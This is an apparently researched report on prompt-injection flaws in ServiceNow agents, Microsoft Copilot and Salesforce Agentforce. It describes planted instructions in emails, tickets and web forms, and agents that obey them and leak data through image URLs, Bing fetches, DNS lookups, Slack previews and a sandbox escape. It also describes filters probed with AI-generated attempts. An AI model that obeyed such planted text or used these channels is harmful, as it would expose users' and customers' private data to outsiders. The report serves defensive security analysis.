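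In the BodySnatcher demonstration, the tool that created records did require approval. It belonged to an agent with the same name as the record agent in the ticket test. If they were the same agent, ServiceNow had probably also removed that agent by the time AppOmni published the ticket attack. It is therefore unclear how many customers were vulnerable without having loosened a setting or built a powerful agent themselves. MIT's AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as "risk research, not an incident report".

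### The dispute over intended behaviour

Costello demonstrated the attack to ServiceNow's security team and sent them a draft of his post. They told him the system was operating "as designed", according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. ServiceNow updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly and emailed customers about them, crediting Costello. The feature was still on by default when AdExchanger published its article in early 2026.

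The two sides largely agree about what happens. Costello told The Hacker News that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from default settings. But he objects to the default, and told AdExchanger that customers should have to turn on communication between agents themselves. He also said the only real fix was to have a person approve the agents' actions, which he admitted would defeat much of the purpose of automating the work.

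ServiceNow can reasonably defend its position because customers want specialised agents that can hand work to each other, and an agent acting for an administrator needs some of the administrator's rights. Making the feature optional would still leave anyone who turned it on at risk. Even without discovery, a single agent that can read and edit tickets could follow the same planted instruction.

But customers could only choose whether to keep the default if they knew what it did. AppOmni says that ServiceNow often grouped agents into teams without users realising it. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, a help page from May 2025, explains that a discoverable agent runs when it matches what a user says, but doesn't mention that other agents may call it. An administrator who read that page before Costello's report had no reason to see the setting as a security decision. Turning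 it off to block other agents would apparently also stop users from reaching the agent by describing what they wanted.

ServiceNow has since changed its product as well as its documentation. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that the company added role masking in December 2025 and made it a required setting. A role mask limits an agent that runs as its user to an approved list of that user's roles. For example, if an administrator can manage tickets, payroll and user accounts, but the agent's mask allows only tickets, the agent can't touch payroll or user accounts when the administrator starts it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that highly privileged people may start agents that should not have high privileges. Chen doesn't say whether Costello's work prompted the change.

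According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, restrictions accumulate as work passes from workflow to agent to tool. The system checks whether the user may start a workflow and removes any roles the workflow's mask doesn't allow. It then checks whether the remaining roles allow access to the agent, applies the agent's own mask, and checks access to the tool in the same way. If a company instead gives an agent its own fixed account, the mask doesn't apply, and the agent may have more rights than the person using it.

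A well-chosen mask should stop a ticket agent from creating administrators. It probably wouldn't stop the copying in Costello's main test, because that attack used only the permissions to read and edit tickets, which a ticket agent needs. Costello also advises separating agents into small teams, which would help more against the copying if it separated the agent that reads outsiders' text from any agent that can edit records.

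Costello's position on the default seems stronger, at least for agents that can change records or send messages. A user read a ticket that the company's permissions should have blocked, and no customer would have asked for that. ServiceNow has already tightened a default without disrupting existing customers. In its 2026 release, Australia, it began blocking access to AI agents on new customer systems unless an administrator had set rules for who could use them, while upgraded systems kept the old behaviour until an administrator opted in. It could introduce agent discovery as an opt-in feature in the same way.

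### A flaw to patch and a setting to choose

The two findings don't divide neatly into a bug and a feature, because BodySnatcher, the bug, also came from settings that ServiceNow had chosen and shipped. But ServiceNow could replace the secret that opened other customers' systems without taking anything away from customers, since none of them had a legitimate use for it. Any change to discovery has drawbacks for the many customers who want their agents to cooperate.

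ServiceNow installed the BodySnatcher fix itself for most cloud customers, and everyone else could check their version number against the CVE record. The ticket attack had no patch, so checking for missing patches would not have revealed the risk. Each company had to find out which of its agents shared a team, which tools could act without approval, and who could write the text those agents read.

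## How emails made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches its user's mailbox to answer questions, so anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text that the assistant may read. Costello, by contrast, needed an account that could file ServiceNow tickets to plant an instruction in one. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly showed that an email, or a link or document that the victim opened, could make Copilot send private data to an outsider.

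The same team found EchoLeak, disclosed in June 2025, and ReLeak, disclosed in December 2026. Both attacks began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ChatMate came between the two, and each needed some action from the victim. CoSnitch affected Microsoft's consumer Copilot, which is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The underlying weakness was public before any of these findings. Bargury (2024), of the security firm Zenity, noted in slides for the Black Hat conference that Copilot read messages from outside the company and didn't distinguish them from internal ones. He wrote that an attacker needed a way in, instructions that took control of the model, and a way out.

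### EchoLeak, from the inbox to the attacker's server

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025 and published the details only after the fix, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study by two researchers at George Washington University, who did not discover the flaw.

Suppose an attacker emails a purchasing manager at a furniture maker about delivery terms and includes instructions for the assistant. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection like this a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA) and checks for it with a classifier, a program that sorts text into suspicious and harmless. According to Information Security Buzz, Aim's email got past the classifier because it read like an ordinary message and never mentioned Copilot or AI.

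The attack takes effect only when the manager asks Copilot a question about delivery terms. Copilot then retrieves the attacker's email along with genuine contracts and messages, and adds it to the model's input. The model follows the email's instructions and searches for something valuable among the material the manager is allowed to see. Researchers call this attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open or approve anything the attacker sent, though ordinary use of the assistant may trigger it. An attacker can make retrieval more likely by writing about subjects that staff often ask about.

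To get the data out, the model writes its answer in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and hides the data in the address of a picture on the attacker's server. The server logs the request for the picture even if the picture doesn't exist, so the attacker can read the data in the log, such as the price the furniture maker pays for oak.

Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed the reference-style Markdown links that Aim used. These links put a short label in a sentence and give the address elsewhere in the text.

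Another barrier was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the manager's browser could load pictures and other material. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetched files from other addresses on request. The browser automatically requested the picture from the Teams service, which then requested it from the attacker's server.

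Aim called the problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning someone had manipulated a language model into leaking information beyond its intended context. As in the ServiceNow ticket attack, permission checks would not have helped, because the manager was allowed to read everything the model used.

EchoLeak's finders described it as the first zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. That claim is hard to check, and the method wasn't entirely new, since Willison had already seen simpler versions in other products. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. It worked on a product companies were using, but the term doesn't mean that criminals used it.

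### SearchLeak needed one click

The security firm Varonis found SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) and published it on 15 June 2026. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the flaw affected Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's mail, files and calendars. Like EchoLeak, the attack hid data in an image address and sent it through a Microsoft service, but the instructions arrived in a link that the victim had to click.

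According to the Russian report *Критический баг в Copilot позволял похищать коды двухфакторной аутентификации* (Хакер, 2026), the attack combined three flaws, none of them serious alone. First, Enterprise Search accepted a search request from the text of a link. An attacker could write instructions there instead of search terms, and Copilot would carry them out when the victim opened the link. The link led to a microsoft.com address, so an employee who checked it would have seen nothing wrong, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

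The instructions told Copilot to find certain emails and put their contents into the address of a picture. Copilot's page was supposed to show HTML (the code used to write web pages) as plain text, which would have kept the browser from loading the picture. But while Copilot was still producing its answer, the page passed the raw HTML to the browser before marking it as text, and the browser requested the picture in that brief gap. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two steps finishes first.

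The content security policy still blocked the attacker's server, so the researchers used Bing, which the policy allowed. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from any address it receives. The browser sent Bing an address on the attacker's server with the data in it, and Bing's servers passed on the data by requesting that address. Getting a server to make requests for an attacker is called server-side request forgery.

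In their demonstration, the researchers stole one-time login codes from a victim's email. These codes expire quickly, but an attacker who already has the victim's password could use one to pass a second-factor check. The victim saw only Copilot "thinking" for a few seconds and then answering.

Varonis called the flaw critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 (medium), partly because the victim had to act, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high) because it judged that no user interaction was needed. Microsoft seems right about the interaction, since Varonis describes a one-click attack, but requiring a click offers little protection when the link is a genuine Microsoft one.

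### CoSnitch and instructions that stayed in memory

In August 2026, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), a set of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. The United Nations University identifies the product as Copilot Personal and notes that the enterprise version had separate problems. CoSnitch is therefore weak evidence about the security of Microsoft 365 Copilot, although employees could expose company data by using a personal assistant for work.

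TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains how Varonis found the flaws. The researchers made requests that Copilot refused, and each time they asked why. Its explanations revealed enough about its safeguards for them to build a link that opened Copilot and ran an attacker's prompt as soon as someone clicked it.

At first this gave access only to what the victim had shared with Copilot in their sessions. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, an attacker could also use the prompt to tell Copilot to collect passwords from emails or copy files. As in the OpenAI case, connectors greatly increased the data one flaw could expose.

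CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's memory, which stores facts and preferences between conversations. An attacker could publish a web page containing hidden instructions, and if the victim asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot saved the instructions to its memory. Copilot could then follow them in later conversations, even though the page was no longer in the model's input.

Varonis says the planted instruction would survive changing the victim's password, cancelling all sessions and re-enrolling the victim's device. That is plausible because those steps remove an intruder who has stolen a login, while the instruction stays in the victim's saved data until somebody finds and deletes it. Varonis also says it would persist "forever", which is probably too strong if the victim can clear the memory.

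Microsoft scored CoSnitch at 8.8 and fixed it in mid-August, about eight months after Varonis reported it. Microsoft has not said what it changed. TechRadar speculates that it told Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. That change alone would make the flaws harder to find but would not remove them.

### ChatMate and the code sandbox

ChatMate applied the attack to Microsoft 365 Copilot again, using Copilot's ability to run code. Copilot can write and run small programs, for example to calculate totals from a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, which should isolate them from other systems.

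The security firm Rubrik found that a document with hidden instructions could make Copilot break out of this sandbox. The victim had to upload the document, so the attack was not zero-click. Ori Lahav, one of the researchers, explained the attack to reporters in Tokyo in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*.

A program could escape the sandbox through CVE-2026-32193, a path traversal flaw in the software that ran the sandbox on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Path traversal uses a specially written file path to reach files outside the folder a program should stay in. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine it ran on did, so an escaped program could contact the attacker.

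In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the attacker had to decide in advance what to ask for, but ChatMate opened a two-way channel between the attacker and the victim's Copilot. In the demonstration, the attacker typed requests on another screen, such as one for every document containing a password, and Copilot answered them. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded document.

Rubrik reported the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8, in February 2026. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in April and paid a $48,000 bounty. Lahav said that a sandbox for AI works on the same principles as any other, and that this one had exposed more to attack than necessary.

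### ReLeak and its three routes out

On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The team now worked as Cato AI Labs because the network security company Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025.

All three attacks began like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's XPIA protections again failed to stop the instructions in the email, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot did not follow direct commands in the email but could be made to follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests.

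The researchers used AI agents to search for wording that worked. Antipov (2026) writes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that the researchers directed the agents, which produced test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. A filter that stops most attempts offers less protection against this method, because an attacker can keep trying with little effort until something gets through.

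#### Pictures fetched by Bing

In the first attack (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot put confidential data into the address of a Markdown image. When the browser loaded the image, Bing fetched the address, sending the data to the attacker's server.

Antipov notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click. Varonis had published SearchLeak in June, after Microsoft announced a fix. Cato reported its three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Bing was again carrying data out of Copilot within about three months of that fix. The public accounts don't show whether Microsoft repaired SearchLeak's link handling and race condition without stopping Bing from fetching outside addresses, or blocked one way of using Bing and missed another.

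#### Documents that sent data after the chat

The second attack (CVE-2026-124132) worked without the browser. Copilot created a file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. Microsoft's background systems then opened the link, which sent the data to the attacker. Cato got this to work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

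In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Closing the chat after noticing a strange answer would therefore not have stopped the theft. A content security policy wouldn't have stopped it either, because it applies only to what the browser loads.

Cloud services may open links in stored files for ordinary reasons, such as making a preview or checking for malware. This is fairly harmless while people write the files, but it can leak data once an assistant can follow an outsider's instructions to put private data into a link and save the file. A later change similarly made previously safe code dangerous in Hardy's compiler.

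#### The code interpreter's network connection

The third attack (CVE-2026-78501) used the code interpreter, which Copilot uses to run programs. Instructions in the email led Copilot to run Python code that sent data directly to an outside server. As Antipov points out, Microsoft promises in its documentation that the sandboxes where this code runs have no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but the researchers found ways around the restriction.

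This failure is harder to excuse than the classifier's. A classifier will sometimes be wrong because it has to judge the meaning of text, but conventional software can stop a program from opening network connections without understanding the program's purpose. Microsoft had told customers that it enforced this restriction, and ChatMate had shown a few months earlier that code in Copilot's sandbox could reach the internet.

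Agents that companies build with Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, two other Microsoft tools, can also use the code interpreter. Antipov says nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected these agents.

### The fixes and their dates

Each of ReLeak's three routes worked on its own. An attacker could also have combined them, though Cato did not demonstrate all three together. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter route on 17 September, the generated documents route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. For about eight weeks after the first fix, Microsoft knew of two other ways to steal the same data that it had not yet closed.

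Infosecurity Magazine calls this a "prompt reaction". That seems fair for the code interpreter, which took four to seven weeks, depending on which day Cato reported it. The other two took roughly 12 to 16 weeks, and EchoLeak and CoSnitch took Microsoft longer. Attackers had no public description of the flaws in the meantime.

Microsoft first scored the code interpreter flaw at 7.4, then raised the score to 8.6. When Infosecurity Magazine wrote about ReLeak, the other two CVE entries were still marked "reserved", meaning the numbers had been assigned but the details were not yet public. Outsiders therefore had only Cato's account of those two flaws.

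The table lists the findings in the order Microsoft fixed them. ReLeak has three rows because each route has its own CVE number.

| Finding | Product | Trigger | Route out | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email that Copilot retrieves | Image address, through Teams | Critical | By June 2025 |
| ChatMate, CVE-2026-32193 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Document that the victim uploads | Escape from the code sandbox | 8.8 | April 2026 |
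| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | One click on a link | Image address, through Bing | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | Announced early June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301 | Consumer Copilot | One click on a link; for the memory attack, summarising a web page | Transfer to the attacker's server | 8.8 | Mid-August 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email that Copilot retrieves | Network connection from the code interpreter | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 |
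| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email that Copilot retrieves | Link in a generated document | Not public | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email that Copilot retrieves | Image address, through Bing | Not public | 15 November 2026 |

Because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, it could fix the flaws for everyone at once, and customers had nothing to install. But unlike companies running ServiceNow's software, they had no version number to check and had to rely on Microsoft's word that a fix worked.

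### Whether the patches fixed the cause

A common criticism of Microsoft's patches is that they close the routes by which data leaves, but the model still follows instructions in the content it reads. The evidence largely supports the second part. Instructions in an email worked in January 2025 and again in the summer of 2026, after Microsoft had changed its defences. Both teams' emails succeeded by looking like normal business text.

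The dates of the ReLeak patches also suggest that the September patch did not stop Copilot from following instructions in emails. All three attacks relied on this behavior. If the September patch had stopped it, the other two attacks would have failed too, and Microsoft would have had little reason to issue two more patches in November. This is only an inference, because Microsoft may have changed its classifier at the same time, and the attacks may have used different wording.

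SearchLeak and CoSnitch are weaker evidence for the criticism than they appear. In both, the main attack put the instructions in a link that submitted them as if the user had typed them, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's requests from outside content might have followed them. The conventional remedy is to run a prompt from a link only after the user has seen and approved it. Only CoSnitch's memory attack depended on Copilot following instructions in a page it was summarising.

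Some routes did not stay closed, so the patches were less effective than the first part of the criticism implies. Data left through Bing in SearchLeak and again in ReLeak. Code in the sandbox reached the internet in ChatMate, which Microsoft fixed in April, and again in ReLeak by August. The technical details may differ within each pair, but Microsoft already had a warning about the component involved.

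Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells products that protect companies' use of AI, so it benefits if customers think Microsoft's own defences are inadequate. But the same team tested Copilot both times, which makes it unusually well placed to compare the results. A successful demonstration doesn't show how many attempts failed, and Cato acknowledges in its report that the defences have evolved. Copilot refused direct commands, which suggests that crude attacks no longer work.

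Whether the verdict is fair depends on what Microsoft could have done. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, it is unreasonable to blame Microsoft for failing to eliminate it. Microsoft still did poorly at limiting what injected instructions could do, because two of ReLeak's three routes used components that researchers had already used to extract data that year. The third route used Copilot's newer ability to create files, which supports Cato's broader point that Copilot gains exfiltration routes as it gains ways to act.

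Reddy and Gujral had recommended several changes after EchoLeak, including a stricter content security policy and access control based on provenance, or where a piece of text came from. A stricter policy could have blocked the Bing route but not the other two, which never passed through the browser. Provenance-based access control could have helped with all three. For example, once Copilot had read an email from outside the company, the system could keep web addresses out of Copilot's answers and files, or stop its code from sending anything out. This would inconvenience an employee who wants a summary of a supplier's email with the links intact, which may be one reason vendors prefer filters.

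Microsoft's usual defence of Copilot is that it shows users only what they are already allowed to see. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* reports that Microsoft said this about a separate bug that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential. The defence is weaker when an outsider gives the instructions, because the harm comes from sending permitted data to someone else.

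### Whether anyone used the flaws

No theft using any of these flaws is publicly known, but the evidence behind that statement is thin.

The conclusion that attackers did not exploit EchoLeak rests mainly on the absence of reported attacks. Aim waited for the fix before publishing its method in June 2025, but someone else could have found it earlier. For SearchLeak, as for BodySnatcher, CISA lists exploitation as "none", according to the security vendor Penligent. That entry reflects known attacks and does not mean that CISA inspected companies' logs.

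Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused CoSnitch, and Cato said it was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak. Both are outside firms that can see their own customers' systems and public reports, but not the activity of everyone who uses Copilot. HeadTopics' account of ChatMate doesn't mention any attacks or any search for them. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", which wrongly suggests that criminals were using it, when the attacks were researchers' demonstrations.

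Victims would also have had trouble noticing these thefts. In the attacks that went through Teams or Bing, the employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, and Microsoft's servers contacted the attacker. In ReLeak's other two attacks, the data left from Microsoft's systems without crossing the victim's network. A company that monitored its own internet traffic for unfamiliar destinations would therefore have found nothing. Microsoft could check much more easily, for instance by searching its servers' past requests for addresses containing customers' data, but the reports on ReLeak don't mention such a search.

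## How a public web form reached customer records through Salesforce Agentforce

Many company websites have a form for people who want to hear from a salesperson. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves what a visitor types as a lead, the record of a possible customer, in the same system that holds the company's existing customer accounts. Two security firms found that instructions typed into such a form could make an AI agent send out customer data. Noma Security published its attack, ForcedLeak, in September 2025, and Zenity Labs published SalesBleed on 24 September 2026.

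Both attacks targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that read and update sales records. Unlike the Drift thefts, which used stolen tokens to query Salesforce, these attacks required no token or login. Noma and Zenity both sell protection for AI agents, but Salesforce repaired the flaws each reported, so there is little doubt that the flaws were real.

### From the form to the agent

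A company's public web form might ask for a name, an employer and a description of what the visitor needs. An attacker can enter a believable name and write instructions for an AI agent in the description. Apostol (2025) says in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* that Noma used this Description field. The field accepts far more text than a customer inquiry needs, about 42,000 characters according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025).

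Salesforce stores the text like any other enquiry, and nothing happens until an employee asks Agentforce to deal with the new lead. The agent then reads the description, follows the instructions in it and looks up other records. This is indirect prompt injection, zero-click in the same sense as EchoLeak. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, says SalesBleed worked "without any interaction from the victim", which slightly overstates it if an employee has to ask about the lead.

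A company can't easily keep strangers' text away from such an agent, because companies often use the agent to read it. Salesforce uses a sales agent on its own leads. Its senior director of sales development, Vanessa Tabbert, says tens of thousands of people fill in a form on its website every day, too many for human staff to contact. Salesforce tells customers to give this kind of agent its own account and permissions. If an agent works through new leads unattended, an attacker may not have to wait for an employee to act.

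The planted lead also stays in the database. Antipov (2026) points out in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that each new request about the lead gives its instructions another chance to work.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Noma got the data out by having the agent write it into an image URL, the method EchoLeak used. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called it a "classic" bug of this kind, and Zenity traces the technique to a demonstration against a Bing agent in June 2023. Itay Ravia, who heads Aim Labs, the group that found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

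Like Copilot, Agentforce had a content security policy that should have blocked images from an attacker's server. But Dataconomy (2025) reports that the policy's list of allowed addresses still included a domain whose registration had expired. A domain that nobody renews eventually goes back on sale. The researchers bought this one for five dollars, according to The Register's *Prompt injection* (2025).

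The browser then checked the picture's domain against the list in Salesforce's policy. The domain was on the list, so the browser sent the request, with the customer data in it, to a server the researchers controlled. The policy listed only domain names, so this check couldn't reveal that one of the domains had a new owner.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had fixed it by 8 September, according to Apostol. Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing its Trusted URLs list on agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The list contains approved outside addresses, and Salesforce would remove any others from an agent's answer before the browser displayed it.

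Recovering the domain alone would have stopped Noma's attack, but not an attacker who found another way to load a picture. Enforcing the list was a broader fix. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce called it a "crucial defense-in-depth control" for use after a successful prompt injection, thereby acknowledging that agents will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. The protection of customer data therefore depended heavily on the list and the software that applied it.

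ForcedLeak's severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Dataconomy says that Noma, which found the flaw, assigned the score. The finder of a flaw has more reason than the supplier to rate it highly, so this 9.4 is weaker evidence of severity than the 9.3 that ServiceNow gave its own BodySnatcher flaw.

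Noma also advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions and to check and clean text from forms, according to Salesforce Ben, a website for Salesforce users. The search is worthwhile because planted leads remain in the database. Filtering new submissions is less reliable because instructions can look like ordinary business text, which is also why Microsoft's classifier missed the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak.

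In April 2026, before Zenity's report, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) described another problem with public forms. Capsule Security had found that attackers could use them to extract data through Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The machine-written entry says the flaws were "exploited in practice", which probably refers to Capsule's own demonstration, as the entry credits Capsule with discovering the flaws and does not name anyone who stole data.

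### SalesBleed and two readings of one address

After Salesforce began enforcing the list, an attacker had to get an unlisted address past the software that removed such addresses, which Zenity did in 2026. Antipov reports that the software mishandled certain domain endings (the last part of a domain name, such as ".com") and certain sequences of special characters.

An agent's answer first passes through a filter, which searches the text for web addresses and removes any that aren't on the allowed list. The browser then displays what remains and fetches any pictures. Each program has its own rules for recognising an address. If the filter's rules don't cover a domain ending, it may treat the address as ordinary text and leave it in place. If it stops reading at an unusual character, it may check only part of the address. In either case, the browser can still recognise the full address and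 contact the server.

Post room staff could make the same mistake if they had to stop all letters going abroad but worked from an incomplete list of countries. If Andorra were missing from the list, they might take it for a village and let a letter through. The postal service would recognize Andorra as a country and deliver the letter there.

Adding the missing endings to the filter would block the addresses Zenity found, but the filter and the browser's page could still treat other addresses differently. A sturdier design would have both use the same code to recognise addresses, or have the filter rebuild the answer from only the parts it can parse.

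Known attacks have defeated trusted-address lists in three ways. EchoLeak used an approved Teams service that would fetch files from unapproved addresses. ForcedLeak used an approved domain that had a new owner. In SalesBleed, the list may have been sound, but the filter failed to recognise an address it should have checked against the list. A company that reviews only the entries on its list would miss this problem.

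### How a domain-name lookup carries data

Poireault says SalesBleed used DNS, the domain name system, to exfiltrate data. DNS translates server names into the numerical addresses computers use to find each other. Before a browser can request a picture from a named server, it has to look up that server's address. The lookup usually goes first to a server run by the company or its internet provider. If that server doesn't have the address stored, it queries the name server responsible for the domain, which the domain's owner can run and monitor.

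The owner of a domain can put almost anything in front of it, where many websites have "www". An attacker who owns a domain can have the agent build a name under it that starts with, for example, a customer's name and the value of its next order. Nobody has looked up that exact name before, so the lookup reaches the attacker's name server, which records it. The data has then left the company, even if the lookup returns no answer.

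The attacker gets the order value even if the web request that normally follows the lookup fails, whether because there is no web server at that address or because the company's firewall blocks the connection. In either case, the employee sees a missing picture. To prevent the leak, a control has to act before the lookup, by removing the address from the answer or by refusing to look up unfamiliar domains.

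A full domain name can have at most 253 characters, so a single lookup can carry a few company names and deal sizes but not a whole customer table. An attacker could spread more data over several lookups. Antipov describes the data as travelling in the browser's request for the picture. This doesn't contradict Poireault, because loading a picture from a new server involves both a lookup and a request.

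According to Antipov, Agentforce could also display a message that security policy had blocked the content when the request carrying the data had already gone out. An employee who saw that message would have reason to think the defence had worked, and might ask about the same lead again.

### What the agent was allowed to read

In Zenity's test, the part of Agentforce that handles general sales questions had permission to read both leads and accounts, according to the Japanese report by 三村 (2026), *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*. Salesforce's permission checks therefore correctly allowed the agent to read the accounts, and the attack involved no privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains rights the system had not granted. Instead, the agent used its own permission on behalf of a stranger who had filled in a form, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

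The permission wasn't obviously a mistake either. A salesperson who receives an enquiry wants to know whether the sender's employer is already a customer, and the agent can find out only by looking at accounts. But that requires checking only one company. In its instructions, Zenity asked for the names and deal sizes of other companies, and according to its report, quoted by Poireault, it could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach, typically including contacts. A tool restricted to accounts that match the lead's employer would have exposed much less.

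Antipov explains that the agent could reach only records available to the user it was working for. A lead opened by a junior salesperson with twenty accounts would expose far less than one opened by the head of sales. His article's title, which describes one malicious lead "against the entire CRM" (the customer database), therefore overstates the exposure.

Blocking outgoing addresses doesn't protect against every use of this access. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an earlier demonstration by Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury. He planted records in Salesforce and waited for a sales representative to ask Einstein, Salesforce's older assistant, about the latest cases. The attack rerouted customer contacts through a domain he controlled. If an agent can change a customer's contact details, the company's staff may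 later send messages meant for that customer to the attacker, and those messages would probably never pass through a filter on the agent's answers.

### Previews and phishing in Slack

Zenity found a second way to send data out when a company had connected Agentforce to Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. When a message contains a link, Slack fetches the page to show a preview. If the agent posted a link to the attacker's server with customer data in the address, Slack sent that data to the server immediately, without anyone clicking the link. Because Slack fetched the page, restrictions in the employee's browser wouldn't have applied, as with the pictures that Bing and Teams fetched for Copilot. According to 三村, this route also relied on getting an unlisted address past the Trusted URLs filter.

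The agent could also post in Slack on the attacker's behalf. Antipov says the problem was in "Reply to a Slack Thread", a standard action Salesforce supplied for agents. It let the agent post without asking the user to confirm, and the message didn't clearly show whose request had produced it. An outsider could therefore fill in a web form and have the company's own agent post a phishing message.

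Employees have less reason to distrust a reply from their company's assistant in an existing conversation than an email from a stranger, especially if the reply mentions a real customer. The person whose question set off the attack might not notice the message either. Showing that person's name on the message would help colleagues know whom to ask about it, but only a confirmation step could stop it from appearing.

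### Reports, fixes and open questions

Zenity reported its findings to Salesforce on 1 June 2026. Poireault says Salesforce fixed the filter on 18 August, while 三村 and Antipov say the fix was confirmed to work on 19 August. Most likely, Salesforce made the change on the 18th and Zenity verified it a day later. The fix came about 11 weeks after the report, compared with six weeks for ForcedLeak.

This fix stopped only the data theft, although Poireault writes that it remediated the issues. The phishing problem took longer to fix. The researchers confirmed on 20 August that Slack messages now identified the person behind them, and on 21 September that the agent had to ask users before posting. Zenity published its report three days later and says the attacks it described no longer work.

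According to 三村, no public material confirms that anyone exploited SalesBleed. A company can check fairly directly by searching its stored leads for the planted text, since an outsider who submits a lead can't log in and delete it. The search should find the text unless the company has removed old enquiries or the agent deleted the lead on the attacker's instructions. Finding such a lead would prove an attempt, but the company would still need records of the agent's answers or of domain lookups to tell whether any data left.

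SalesBleed has no CVE numbers, so customers can't look it up in the public catalogue or find an official severity score. The Copilot flaws received CVE numbers even though Microsoft fixed them on its own servers, so the fact that Salesforce runs the affected service doesn't fully explain why SalesBleed has none.

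## Data shown to the wrong people without an intruder

Data can reach the wrong people or programs without anyone stealing a token or planting an instruction. A different control failed in each of four incidents from 2025 and 2026. In 2025, a fault at Asana, which makes software for assigning and tracking work, could show one company's data to another. In 2026, the AI service 302.ai left customers' files in cloud storage that anyone could open, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that companies had told it not to use, and search engines listed conversations that people had shared from Anthropic's Claude.

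### 302.ai's public storage

302.ai, run by a Hong Kong company founded in 2020, sells access to many developers' models through one service. The news site Cybernews reported in *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* (October 2026) that its researchers had found one of 302.ai's Microsoft Azure storage buckets open to the public. A bucket is a container for files, and its owner decides whether people must prove who they are before reading them. This one required no authentication, so anyone who found it could read its contents, whereas the researchers who found the McHire flaw had needed an account.

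The bucket held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes. Pictures, video and audio made up about 22.3 terabytes, and much of this was probably machine-generated and harmless. The more sensitive material included more than 144,000 chat logs, under 1% of the files, which contained users' prompts and the models' replies. Some logs included birth dates, contact details or home addresses. Over 26,000 zip archives also held conversations and files from them. Cybernews doesn't say whether the archives repeat the logs, so adding the two numbers could count some conversations twice.

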